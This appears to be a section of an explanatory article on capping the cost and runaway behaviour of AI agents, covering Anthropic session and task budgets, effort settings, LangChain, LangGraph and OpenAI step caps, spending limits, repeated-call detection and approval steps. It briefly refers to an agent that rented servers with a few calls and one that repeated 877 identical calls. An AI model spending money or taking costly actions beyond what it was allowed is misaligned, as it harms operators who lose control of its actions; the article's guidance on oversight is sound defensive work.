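*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a walkthrough that Anthropic published in July, describes a test in which a research agent had to write a market brief on observability software, which companies use to monitor their computer systems. Avilla deliberately set a low spending cap of $0.10, and the session paused at $0.12 after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written any of the brief. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent finished after more than 100 further calls, at a total cost of $1.83.

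Ten of the first 11 calls were web searches, which together cost $0.10 at the published rate. Search fees probably made up most of the $0.12, although Avilla says the cap covers only token costs.

A session budget applies to each session separately, so a budget of this kind would not have limited the total across the 280 Codex sessions. It also counts only what Anthropic charges for, so it leaves out rented servers like the DN42 agent's.

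### Effort and the limit on one response

Developers can also set an effort level, which changes how much work Claude tends to do without giving it a numeric limit. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. The default is medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and high on the other models that have the setting.

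Lower effort saves money but can make an agent stop too early. Anthropic notes that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, at low effort with a long agent prompt.

Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes a menu in the Claude app where people can choose the effort level. Higher levels use up their allowance faster. The effort setting is available in both Managed Agents and the ordinary API, so it works with both session budgets and task budgets.

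A separate setting, `max_tokens`, cuts off a single response when it reaches a set length. It can't end a runaway loop, because the limit applies to each response separately. A run with 50 successive tool calls consists of 51 responses, and each could stay under the limit.

### A research run with two limits

Task budgets don't work in Managed Agents, so a single run can't use both of Anthropic's budgets. A developer who wants an advisory budget below an enforced cap can set a task budget and enforce the cap in their own harness.

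Suppose each search adds 1,500 new tokens and the final report takes 3,000. The developer sets a task budget of 60,000 tokens and has the harness enforce a cap of 90,000, counted the same way.

| New tokens | Searches | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 57,000 | 38 | The countdown shows 3,000, just enough for the report. Claude should stop searching and write it. |
| 60,000 | 40 | If Claude has kept searching, the task budget is now spent, but the run continues. |
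| 87,000 | 58 | The harness refuses further searches and asks for a report based on the evidence so far. |
| 90,000 | 58 | Claude finishes the report, and the harness ends the run. |

The harness has to intervene 3,000 tokens before the cap, or the run will end after 60 searches with no report. With a 2,000-token prompt, the run that continues to the cap makes about 1.5 times as many searches as the one that stops on time, but the model reads about 2.3 times as much input.

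In Managed Agents, the same run would have only the enforced cap. It could pause mid-research with nothing written, as Avilla's did, and the developer would have to decide whether to pay for the rest.

### Caps in common frameworks

Frameworks offer simpler caps, most of which count steps. LangChain's original agent loop, now in a "classic" package, has a `max_iterations` setting that defaults to 15. Each iteration is one decision by the model plus the resulting tool calls. Developers who remove the limit risk an infinite loop. When a run reaches the limit, the loop normally returns a fixed message that it has stopped. LangChain's *AgentExecutor* also describes an alternative setting that calls the model one last time to write an answer from the steps so far.

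The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has a setting called `max_turns`. A turn is one model call together with any tool calls it requests. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Running agents* lists the default as 10.

| Cap | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain `max_iterations` | rounds of the agent loop | 15 | fixed message, or an answer if the developer chooses |
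| LangGraph recursion limit | super-steps | 10,007 | error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK `max_turns` | model calls | 10 | error, or a message the developer supplies |

The run that nirgi described, with 17 model calls, would have exceeded the defaults for both `max_iterations` and `max_turns` but stayed far below LangGraph's. The run's roughly 35 super-steps would also have exceeded an older LangGraph default of 25, according to The Neural Base, a site about fixing software errors.

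Stopping a run with an error can lose the work done so far. nirgi noted that LangGraph's error doesn't return the intermediate results to the program that started the run. A user of the OpenAI library reported the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*.

LangGraph developers can have the workflow track its remaining steps and return its results before it reaches the limit, as LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes. They can also save the state after every super-step and resume with a higher limit. For the Agents SDK, OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how to replace the error raised at the limit with a prepared message that asks the user to narrow the request. This message is more helpful than an error, but it doesn't give the user a partial answer.

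LangChain's newer agents can have separate caps on model calls and tool calls. `ModelCallLimitMiddleware` can count model calls across several runs in the same conversation. Tool calls are unlimited by default. When a developer sets a limit, LangChain by default blocks the excess calls but lets the model continue. A model that keeps generating blocked tool calls would still cost money, so the developer should cap model calls as well.

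None of these framework caps is in dollars, but Docker's tool for running agents lets developers cap a run's cost, tokens or time. When a run reaches a limit, it stops with a message identifying that limit. Runs have no budget unless the developer sets one.

All these caps work only if they cover the code that repeats, and in several of the projects Hou and colleagues examined, they did not cover it.

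### OpenAI's and Google's own controls

OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` setting limits calls to its built-in tools, such as web search, within one response. The API should ignore any further attempts, but two users report that it hasn't always done so. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a research model often made more than 100 searches with a limit of 5. In *Max_tool_calls exceeded*, a model completed 18 searches with a limit of 10.

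The cause may be that the search count returned to zero when the server compacted the history. In the second user's record, the model made eight searches, the server compacted the history, and the model made ten more before the limit took effect. This is evidence from one run, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. Anthropic states that compaction on its servers doesn't reset a task budget, but a developer whose own code shortens the history has to pass on the remaining budget.

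OpenAI and Google have effort settings too. According to Docker, GPT-5.6 and later models accept levels from none to max. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort* describes Google's equivalent for Gemini, a thinking level. Both settings control how much the model reasons, so they don't guarantee a particular number of tool calls.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only send a notification, from hard monthly limits for a project or a whole organization. Once spending reaches a hard limit, further requests fail. OpenAI warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

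Before OpenAI published that guide, a user reported in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* that a project had spent $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap. Another user replied that hard caps hadn't worked for about a year, but the first user disputed this. A developer who relies on such a cap may want to test it with a small amount first.

A monthly limit also catches overspending that a cap on each session would miss, such as from hundreds of runs started by mistake. But a single runaway loop can use up the month's budget and stop every other application in the project.

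### Choosing how high to set a cap

A spending cap on each run limits the loss when an agent gets stuck, but a low cap also interrupts useful work. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks a month, and five of them get stuck and spend until something stops them. If 1% of normal runs cost more than $2 and almost none cost more than $20, a $2 cap would interrupt about 100 normal runs a month. A $20 cap would interrupt almost none and would limit spending on the five stuck runs to about $100 in total.

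With a cap of $2, the five stuck runs cost $10 in total, but the cap interrupts about 100 normal runs. With a cap of $20, the stuck runs cost $100 and almost every normal run finishes. The higher cap adds $90 in waste, or about 90 cents for each interruption it avoids, which most operators would probably accept. If 500 runs got stuck instead of five, the higher cap would add $9,000, and the lower cap would look much better. Operators therefore need to know how often their own agents get stuck, and they can't take that figure from published incidents.

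The right level for a cap also depends on what happens to an interrupted run. If the run pauses with its work intact and somebody can respond, a low cap causes little more than a delay. If it ends with an error and loses its results, the operator pays for the work twice. A low cap can often interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Nearly all the runs that Smékal's first cap interrupted completed successfully under a higher one.

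Reaching a cap doesn't show whether the agent was making progress. When Avilla's session paused, the agent had made 11 calls and written nothing, but a stuck agent might have done the same. LangChain says LangGraph's recursion error can come from an endless cycle or from a complex workflow that needs more steps. Someone has to read the record of the run before deciding whether to raise the limit.

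### Detecting repeated calls

A harness can do part of that checking automatically by storing the tool, arguments and result of each call and intervening when the same combination has appeared, say, three times. In the *SWE-Marathon* run with 877 identical calls in a row, checking only the tool and arguments would have caught the repetition at the third call and could have prevented the other 874.

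At that point, the harness can insert a reminder instead of ending the run. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a reminder led Qwen3-Coder-30B to ask for help much more often. Their detector looked for signs of a blocked task rather than repetition alone, so the result is only indirect evidence that a repeated-call check would help. Most of the calls that Ye and colleagues' training removed were repeats, but the researchers didn't test whether a repeated-call check could remove them.

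For an agent waiting for a slow job, a time limit works better than a limit on repeated calls. If an agent keeps rewording a useless search, the harness needs a rule based on the results, such as the one that withdraws the search tool after five useless results.

### Pausing for approval

Caps and repetition checks respond to calls the agent has already made, whereas an approval step makes the harness pause before a chosen kind of call, such as a purchase or a deletion, and wait for a person's decision. An approval step suits the DN42 case best, because a few calls were enough to rent the servers.

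OpenAI's guide *Running agents* treats approval as an expected pause, after which the run continues from the same state. If a person refuses approval, the model receives a message and can try something else. The developer can write that message to suggest a safer alternative. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a person can still answer a pending request after the session reaches its budget, but the agent doesn't continue until the developer changes or removes the budget.

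The closest experimental evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave agents a tool for handing a problem to a human. Far fewer blocked runs reached the step limit when agents had this tool. The agent decided when to involve a person, whereas with an approval step the developer decides that in advance.

Approving a request takes a person's time, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply. The agent makes fewer requests if it asks only about actions that cost more than a set amount or are hard to undo.

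The position of the pause in the code also matters. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a LangGraph node restarts from its beginning after a pause, so it repeats anything it did before the pause. If a node ordered a server and then paused for approval to order another, approving the second order would also repeat the first.
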